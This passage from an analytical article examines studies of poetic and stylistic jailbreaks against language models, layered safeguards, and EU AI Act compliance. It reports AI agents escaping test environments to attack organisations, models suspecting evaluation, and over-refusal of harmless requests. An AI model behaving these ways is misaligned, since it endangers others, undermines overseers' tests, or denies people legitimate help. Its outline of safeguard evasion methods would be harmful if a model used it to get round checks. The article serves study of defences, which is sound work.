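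The same prompts work on models from many companies. In the story study, Bisconti and colleagues suggest that neural networks may converge on similar internal structures whatever their training, and so have the same weaknesses, but they do not test this hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that companies train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse by similar methods. Anthropic's models also refused most of the prompts that got past Google's, which counts against the idea that all such models must share a weakness to the same degree.

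A refusal does not prove that a model recognized the harmful content behind the wording. In the story study, models that refused rarely pointed out the harmful content in the tale, and the researchers suspect that the models refused more from general caution than because they recognized it. The study did not include harmless tales for comparison, which would have shown whether the models were refusing because of the harmful content or because of the story form.

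## What the tests show about products in use

Besides the model's refusal, a commercial chatbot can have other protections that keep harmful answers from users. Icaro Lab's tests measured refusals and showed little about those other protections, so the lab's success rates do not predict how often such prompts would work in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

### From the test to the chatbot

The researchers sent single text messages through the companies' developer interfaces, at default safety settings. In a company's chatbot app, by contrast, the model usually gets standing instructions before the user's first message (Anthropic publishes the ones for Claude). The user can also try again after a refusal, and the company can link everything the user writes to one account.

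Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that they did not assess later filters or the safety systems that businesses build around a model, and that such systems could weaken or even strengthen the effect of verse. They describe their study as confined to "raw model inference", meaning the model's answers without any surrounding systems, but also write that the results reflect "the robustness of standard deployments". These descriptions don't fit together well. A company may run some filters on everything that passes through its developer interface, so the researchers probably tested each model together with whatever filters its provider applies there, which will have differed between companies.

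### One message through the layers

Layered safeguards combine refusal training with separate filters and account monitoring. The large companies describe similar systems, and five kinds of protection can apply to a single message.

A company's first control is deciding which model an account may use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields have to apply for Mythos.

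A classifier then examines the request. This is a separate AI system that sorts requests or answers into categories, such as harmful and harmless. When Fable's classifiers block a request, one of Anthropic's Opus models answers instead of Fable.

If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. If it starts to answer, further checks apply. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers", which monitor the model as it generates an answer on a sensitive subject and can stop it midway. The company also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in real time.

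The last layer looks across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Google (2026) uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse of its consumer products. A company can ban an account or treat it more strictly. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse more requests when a user appears to be high risk.

For the filters and the model together, the arithmetic is simple:

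harmful answers that reach the user = share of requests the model answers × share of those answers the filters miss

If a model answers 80 per cent of reworded requests and the filters miss 1 per cent of those answers, a harmful answer reaches the user 0.8 per cent of the time. If the rewording also causes the filters to miss 50 per cent of the answers, the figure is 40 per cent. How often harmful answers reach users therefore depends as much on the filters' miss rate as on the model's answer rate. Icaro Lab's studies do not provide the miss rate for any product.

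Verse probably affects some filters more than others. A classifier that reads the request receives the same poem as the model, and may fail for the same reason if it was trained mostly on blunt requests. A classifier that reads the answer has an easier task, because the instructions must be clear enough to use. An activation classifier depends on the model's internal signal of harm, which some poems may weaken.

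### What the researchers could observe

The researchers received only the final text, so they could not tell which layer had produced a refusal. Some filters may return an error message instead of an answer, and Galisai and colleagues do not explain how they handled such cases. If they left them out of the count, the success rates for those products are too high.

Some safeguards are hard for outsiders to detect. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic planned in June 2026 to lower the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling users, when they asked about building leading AI models. After an outcry, the company agreed to openly switch such requests to a weaker model. Under the original plan, a tester who got a poor answer could not have known that a safeguard caused it.

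An attack success rate doesn't reflect account monitoring. If the company closes a person's account a day after they get an answer, they still have the answer, and the researchers would count it as a success. But the person can't keep asking, which matters for any project that needs many answers.

The filters also cover fewer subjects than the lab's tests. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Most of the 15 kinds of harm in the 31-model test are unrelated to these subjects. Even the "cyber offence" category consists of AILuminate requests about intellectual property and privacy, which a classifier for hacking would be unlikely to block. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also exclude fraud and scams, although the company has separate classifiers for some related subjects. For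 defamation or reckless financial advice, refusal training may be the main protection in the finished product too.

### How the companies responded

Before publishing the poetry study, the researchers contacted all nine companies to warn them and share the full dataset. Farrant reported on 1 December 2025 that only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study.

Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, responded in a statement published by The Guardian (2025) on 30 November and, in Spanish, by the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta. She said the company takes a systematic approach with several layers, which includes updating its filters to detect harmful intent behind artistic wording.

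Five months later, Google's models still gave unsafe answers to most of the rewritten prompts in the 31-model test, so the wider problem of rewording remained, at least through the developer interface. This doesn't prove that the updates failed, because the test contained no verse and the new filters may protect only the Gemini app.

In April 2026, Prandi complained to PC Gamer that the providers had not responded. This conflicts with Anthropic's reply in 2025, unless he meant a later attempt to contact them about the new test.

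Anthropic gave a fuller answer in May. Its spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told Metz and Hsu, whose article The Indian Express reprinted, that Claude has many layers of protection and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." This is a fair description of the design, since the layers are separate systems. But the same wording may get past more than one layer, and how often that happens has to be measured. None of these statements from Anthropic or Google includes a result for poems.

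Maheshwary's claim has some support from practice. Anthropic discovered through monitoring that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies, but the earlier layers had not kept the hackers from using Claude. Metz and Hsu add that experts consider monitoring flawed, because companies have to follow an enormous volume of activity and are reluctant to bar legitimate customers.

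### What classifiers stop and what they cost

Any defence can fail by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. The lab's success rates count only the first kind of failure, so a model that refused every poem, even the harmless ones, would have had a perfect score.

Anthropic can shift the balance between these errors by changing what it calls the safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic intends to allow requests to debug code or fix known flaws, so blocking one is a mistake. Other activities, such as scanning public systems, mostly serve defence but could help an attacker. Anthropic expects many of these requests to pass but still blocks a large fraction.

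Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic calls a technique "universal" if it works on many different harmful tasks with a single model, so a poem that obtained only one dangerous answer from Fable 5 would not have counted. The poetry study uses the word in a different sense.

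Outsiders soon challenged the result. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed, shortly after the June launch, to have broken the model with a prompt, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. By 1 July, after a reported jailbreak had prompted US export controls, the company had brought Fable 5 back with an additional classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, wrote that the classifier blocks the technique used in that jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is a strong result against one known attack, but it is little evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one, just as good results on AILuminate were little evidence of how models would handle reworded requests.

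How often the safeguards block harmless requests is harder to determine. Anthropic stated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure includes harmful requests that were rightly blocked, but harmful requests are presumably rare. If one session in 1,000 were harmful and the safeguards triggered in 40 of the 1,000, at least 39 of the 40 would be mistakes. Some mistakes were obvious. Soon after the launch, Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" was enough to make Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model.

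Safety controls often refuse people who defend computer networks, because their work resembles an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were meeting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded by giving defenders it had vetted a more permissive version of GPT-5.6. The decision to answer then depends partly on who is making the request, which has the advantage of staying the same when the style of the request changes.

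Later versions of Fable seem to refuse fewer harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 40 per cent for biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If they stop as many harmful requests and people use the two versions in similar ways, at least 55 of every 100 blocks by Fable 5.1 were unnecessary. So a company can sometimes reduce wrong refusals without weakening protection, though these figures do not measure how the new classifiers handle literary wording.

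### Training models against varied attacks

OpenAI has also tried to strengthen the model itself. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training in which other AI models invent attacks and the main model learns to resist them. This is close to the obvious remedy for the weakness Icaro Lab found, which is to train models to refuse harmful requests in many more kinds of wording.

A model trained to resist jailbreaks may learn to recognise only the attacks it practised on, rather than harm itself. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that was not used to produce the training data. It also ran longer tests in which unfamiliar attackers could read each answer and change their approach. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models in both kinds of test. OpenAI switched off its production filters for these tests, so they mainly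 measure the model's own refusals, as Icaro Lab's tests do.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may reflect the choice of prompts. For at least the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, OpenAI says attackers designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. Because the rates depend on the prompts chosen, they are not directly comparable with the results for poems.

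Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5 per cent. A small rate can matter a great deal when an attacker may try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.915ⁿ

which is about 36 per cent for five attempts and 83 per cent for 20. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse a close variation, but an attacker also learns from each refusal. OpenAI's longer tests allow for this by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt. In a finished product, repeated attempts also give the monitoring systems more to detect, so the layers can support each other in a way that a test with one message cannot show.

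OpenAI reported that, despite its better resistance, Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary warnings in the company's tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same claim but gives no figure for either kind of error. Fortune, however, reported that Astra might refuse some legitimate cybersecurity work.

Any improvement from Astra's training may not last from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for the next release. OpenAI reports there that jailbreak resistance fell in both new models and that it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response.

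OpenAI describes the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests by subject (biology, violence and cybersecurity) and by the kind of model that wrote them. It does not sort them by style, so a reader can't tell whether the training would help against verse, bureaucratic language or a theological debate. OpenAI could easily add the refusal rate for the same requests in several styles, next to the refusal rate for harmless requests in those styles.

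### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI trains its own to consult the company's safety rules while reasoning. A model that interprets a poem before answering it should be more likely to detect a harmful request.

Icaro Lab's results give only mixed support to the idea that reasoning helps models resist harmful requests written as poems. On the generated poems, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before answering, did much better than the ordinary Kimi K2, but on the curated poems both gave unsafe answers 75 per cent of the time. Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral Medium, did worse on the generated poems than Mistral Large, with 77 per cent of its answers unsafe compared with 69 per cent. Each pair differs in more than reasoning, and Kimi K2 Thinking was also one of the judges. A fair test would use one model with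 its reasoning switched on and off, and would include harmless poems.

Reasoning may also complicate the tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported. A theological debate that asks for dangerous instructions looks much like a test. If a newer model refuses it for that reason, its score will overstate how safely it responds to a real attacker who writes more naturally.

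### Models that anyone can download

Most of the safety layers run on a company's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its parameters, including any effects of refusal training. They can run the model without filters on requests or answers, and without an account that a company could monitor or close.

They can also alter the parameters. In the article that The Indian Express reprinted, Metz and Hsu describe a method called Heretic that removes a model's guardrails with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told them that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that people could now do it from a phone. That is less surprising given Arditi and colleagues' 2024 experiments on the refusal direction.

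Rewording a request matters most for the models that companies keep on their own servers, because an attacker who could remove a model's refusals would not need a poem to get past them. The lab found that which company made a model matters more than whether the model is open. That may be right about refusals in a single exchange, but the comparison leaves out that a proprietary model can have protections its user cannot remove.

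A business that offers an open-weight model through its own service can add filters and monitoring, so the model's rate in the 31-model test is a poor estimate for a product with good filters. The rate could also be far too low for a private copy with the refusals removed.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

Metz and Hsu describe several cases of real or simulated misuse and attribute none of them to verse. People have used AI systems to spread conspiracy theories, and state-sponsored hackers have used Claude. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to plan a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling it a "simulation". LayerX found a loophole in Claude that could be exploited with a few plain sentences about testing a network. Attackers with methods this simple have little reason to write poetry, although one who did might leave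 no public evidence of it.

A draft scale from Anthropic for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks helps distinguish a striking technique from a dangerous one. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The total sets its level, from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

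A jailbreak that scores zero on the first point is rated level 0, however well the technique works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Rewording requests as poems would probably score high for ease of use, since a language model can write the poems, and for ease of discovery, since newspapers around the world have reported the idea. The curated poems about cyberattacks covered several kinds of attack and usually succeeded, which suggests some breadth. But the rating depends first on whether those answers would have given an attacker anything new, which the lab's judges did not assess.

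## The claim that the models fall short of European rules

Galisai and colleagues conclude from the 31-model test that probably no provider does well enough to guarantee compliance with the European Union's robustness requirements. They also write that none of the systemic risks in the Code of Practice appears to be adequately controlled. They take the similar rates across the different risks as a hint of "a generalized governance failure".

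On the day the poetry study came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI models' safety features can be circumvented with poetry, research finds* that the researchers thought the leading companies' safety features fell below the standard of the AI Act and the Code. Bisconti and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They don't accuse any company of breaking the law, but argue that regulators risk relying on fixed benchmarks, which overstate safety because a small change in wording can substantially change how a model behaves.

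The researchers exaggerate the effect when they write that a change of style can reduce refusal rates "by an order of magnitude". With the generated poems, the share of safe answers fell from 92 to 57 per cent overall. The largest drop, for DeepSeek's V3.1 chat model, was from 91 to 23 per cent, a factor of four.

### What the law asks of providers

The AI Act explicitly requires robustness, but the requirement applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or banks use to judge creditworthiness. Conformity assessment, which Bisconti and colleagues mention, is also part of the rules for those systems. A package of amendments has postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

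The models in Icaro Lab's tests come under a different part of the Act. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those as capable as the most advanced models. It may not cover some of the smaller models in the 31-model test, such as GPT-OSS 20B.

Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* shows. Providers must also report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

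The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Independent experts wrote the code, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake among the chairs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was already doing.

A company that signs the chapter first identifies the systemic risks of its model and works out how each could lead to harm. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with limits that the company itself has set and justified. These limits must include a safety margin that allows for people getting round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it and assess it again before going ahead.

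The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. This is the closest thing to a robustness requirement for these models. Possible safeguards include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users.

Before release, the company sends the results and its reasons for going ahead to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company must keep this report up to date and monitor the model after release. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company must send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to someone's health.

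Signing the Code is voluntary. Bertuzzi lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and Google as signatories of its safety chapter. Meta has not signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence.

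### Enforcement since August 2026

When the poetry study appeared, the duties already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

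The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests covered safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which are relevant to jailbreaks. The other covered copyright and training data.

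The best-known cases so far involve AI agents that broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about these incidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

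None of these steps concerns reworded prompts. The Commission did not immediately answer Bertuzzi's questions about the poetry study in November 2025, and the AI Office appears to have published no response to Icaro Lab's work since.

### What the risk categories contain

Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks. Icaro Lab's researchers sorted AILuminate's harm categories under those risks, but differently in each study.

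| Risk in the Code | Core of the Code's definition | Harms in the 31-model test | Harms in the poetry study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials | Weapons capable of mass killing | Weapons capable of mass killing |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Intellectual property, privacy | Intellectual property, privacy, violent crimes, non-violent crimes |
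| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Violent and non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, sexual content, hate, defamation, four kinds of specialised advice | Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, sexual content, hate, defamation, specialised advice |
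| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | None | Privacy (a partial match), intellectual property (a weak one) |

Galisai and colleagues report an attack success rate of 56 per cent for cyber offence, but this is the share of unsafe answers to reworded requests about intellectual property and privacy. Helping someone copy a protected work would count towards it, although that is not a cyberattack. If AILuminate contains requests about hacking, most of them probably belong under non-violent crimes, which the researchers placed under harmful manipulation. The 56 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of whether the models would help with the attacks that the Code describes.

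The curated poems about cyberattacks, with their rate of 78 per cent, are better evidence on this point because they covered real subjects such as malware and password cracking. But there were only six of them, and the models were older.

The harmful manipulation category fits the Code even less well. A request for pornography or for help with an assault is not an attempt to mislead a population. Election advice comes closest, but one bad answer about voting is much less than a campaign to mislead voters.

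This category also contains 12 of the 15 kinds of harm, or about four-fifths of the prompts, so its rate of 54.7 per cent could hardly differ much from the 55.1 per cent for all the rewritten prompts. The similarity between the risks, which Galisai and colleagues interpret as a governance failure, is therefore partly a result of how they grouped the requests.

The grouping also affects which risk ranks highest. In their abstract, Galisai and colleagues name chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as the highest category, at 57.5 per cent. If they had kept the poetry study's grouping and counted each kind of harm equally, cyber offence would have ranked highest, at about 60 per cent. The grouping makes almost no difference for the generated poems, where cyber offence is at about 48 per cent either way.

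Weapons capable of mass killing closely match the Code's subject matter, but the Code concerns answers that significantly lower the barriers for an attacker or increase the damage an attack could do. The judge models labelled answers unsafe without measuring either effect.

The other kinds of harm are also relevant to the law. The Code directs signatories to consider privacy, child sexual abuse material, and violent or hateful content when they look for further systemic risks. The Commission's list of large-scale harms in August 2026 also included threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Privacy fits much better there than under cyber offence. The researchers could have avoided the problem by reporting each of these harms under its own name.

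The claim about every risk in the Code is also unjustified, because the 31-model test has no category for loss of control. Two Claude models had perfect scores on weapons, which does not suggest inadequate control.

### Whether a score can show a breach

The claim that probably no provider's performance would guarantee compliance is literally true but weak. No test score could guarantee compliance, since even following the whole Code doesn't. Readers are likely to think the claim means that the companies are probably breaking the law, which would take much more evidence to show.

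Bisconti and colleagues mainly argue that a provider who tests only with blunt requests will overestimate how safe its model is, because people can disguise harmful requests as translation, interpretation or fiction. They want regulators to require tests that vary style and narrative framing, in addition to the usual benchmarks. The argument is sound, although DexAI could profit from such a requirement.

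The Code largely supports this claim. Signatories must test how well their safeguards resist jailbreaking, using testers who are at least as good at getting answers out of a model as the people likely to misuse it. Almost anyone can ask a language model to reword a request, so a company that never tried this would struggle to meet that standard. The testing must also include open-ended exploration and guard against models having trained on the test data, a known weakness of public benchmarks. Bisconti and colleagues are mistaken if they think the Code accepts fixed benchmarks alone, but they could be right that some companies rely on them too heavily.

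The argument against inferring a breach is that compliance depends on how a provider manages risk as a whole. A company could release a model that often answers reworded requests if its other safeguards kept the systemic risks acceptable. Under the Code, signatories should also consider the software around a model and how they distribute it. Icaro Lab's tests did not cover all of those safeguards or measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

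By the same reasoning, a low attack success rate would not prove compliance. Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the 31-model test, could still be in breach if it failed to report a serious incident involving the model. The defence based on other safeguards is weaker for open-weight models, which people can run without the company's filters. The Code requires safeguards that suit how a company releases its model, so a high rate on an open-weight model with systemic risk is more worrying than the same rate on a model behind good filters.

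A high score can still give a regulator a reason to investigate. Signatories must update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have seriously undermined their case for the model's safety. A published method that gets past a company's safeguards could be such a development, at least if it works on the finished product and involves one of the systemic risks. The AI Office could ask what a company did after Icaro Lab published its results, and a failure to do anything would be better evidence of a breach than the score.

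The Code also provides a way to measure how much the safeguards contribute, which the lab could not do. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including, in most cases, the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator could send the same reworded requests to that version and to the public one, then compare the results.

### The OECD's incident entry

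The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor's entry *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* classifies the poetry study as an "AI incident" on the grounds that the models' failures directly led to harm. It describes the harm as psychological and lists consumers and the general public among those affected.

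The OECD entry describes a controlled test poorly. The researchers asked for the answers themselves, withheld the curated poems and reported no injury to anyone. An AI system wrote both the summary and the reasoning behind the classification, and the page carries a notice that the information should not be treated as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. The entry is therefore not evidence that an international body examined the study and found that it had caused harm.

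The monitor also records hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm, and that label would have suited the study better. A provider would also have had no serious incident to report under the Code, because the researchers' test harmed no one.
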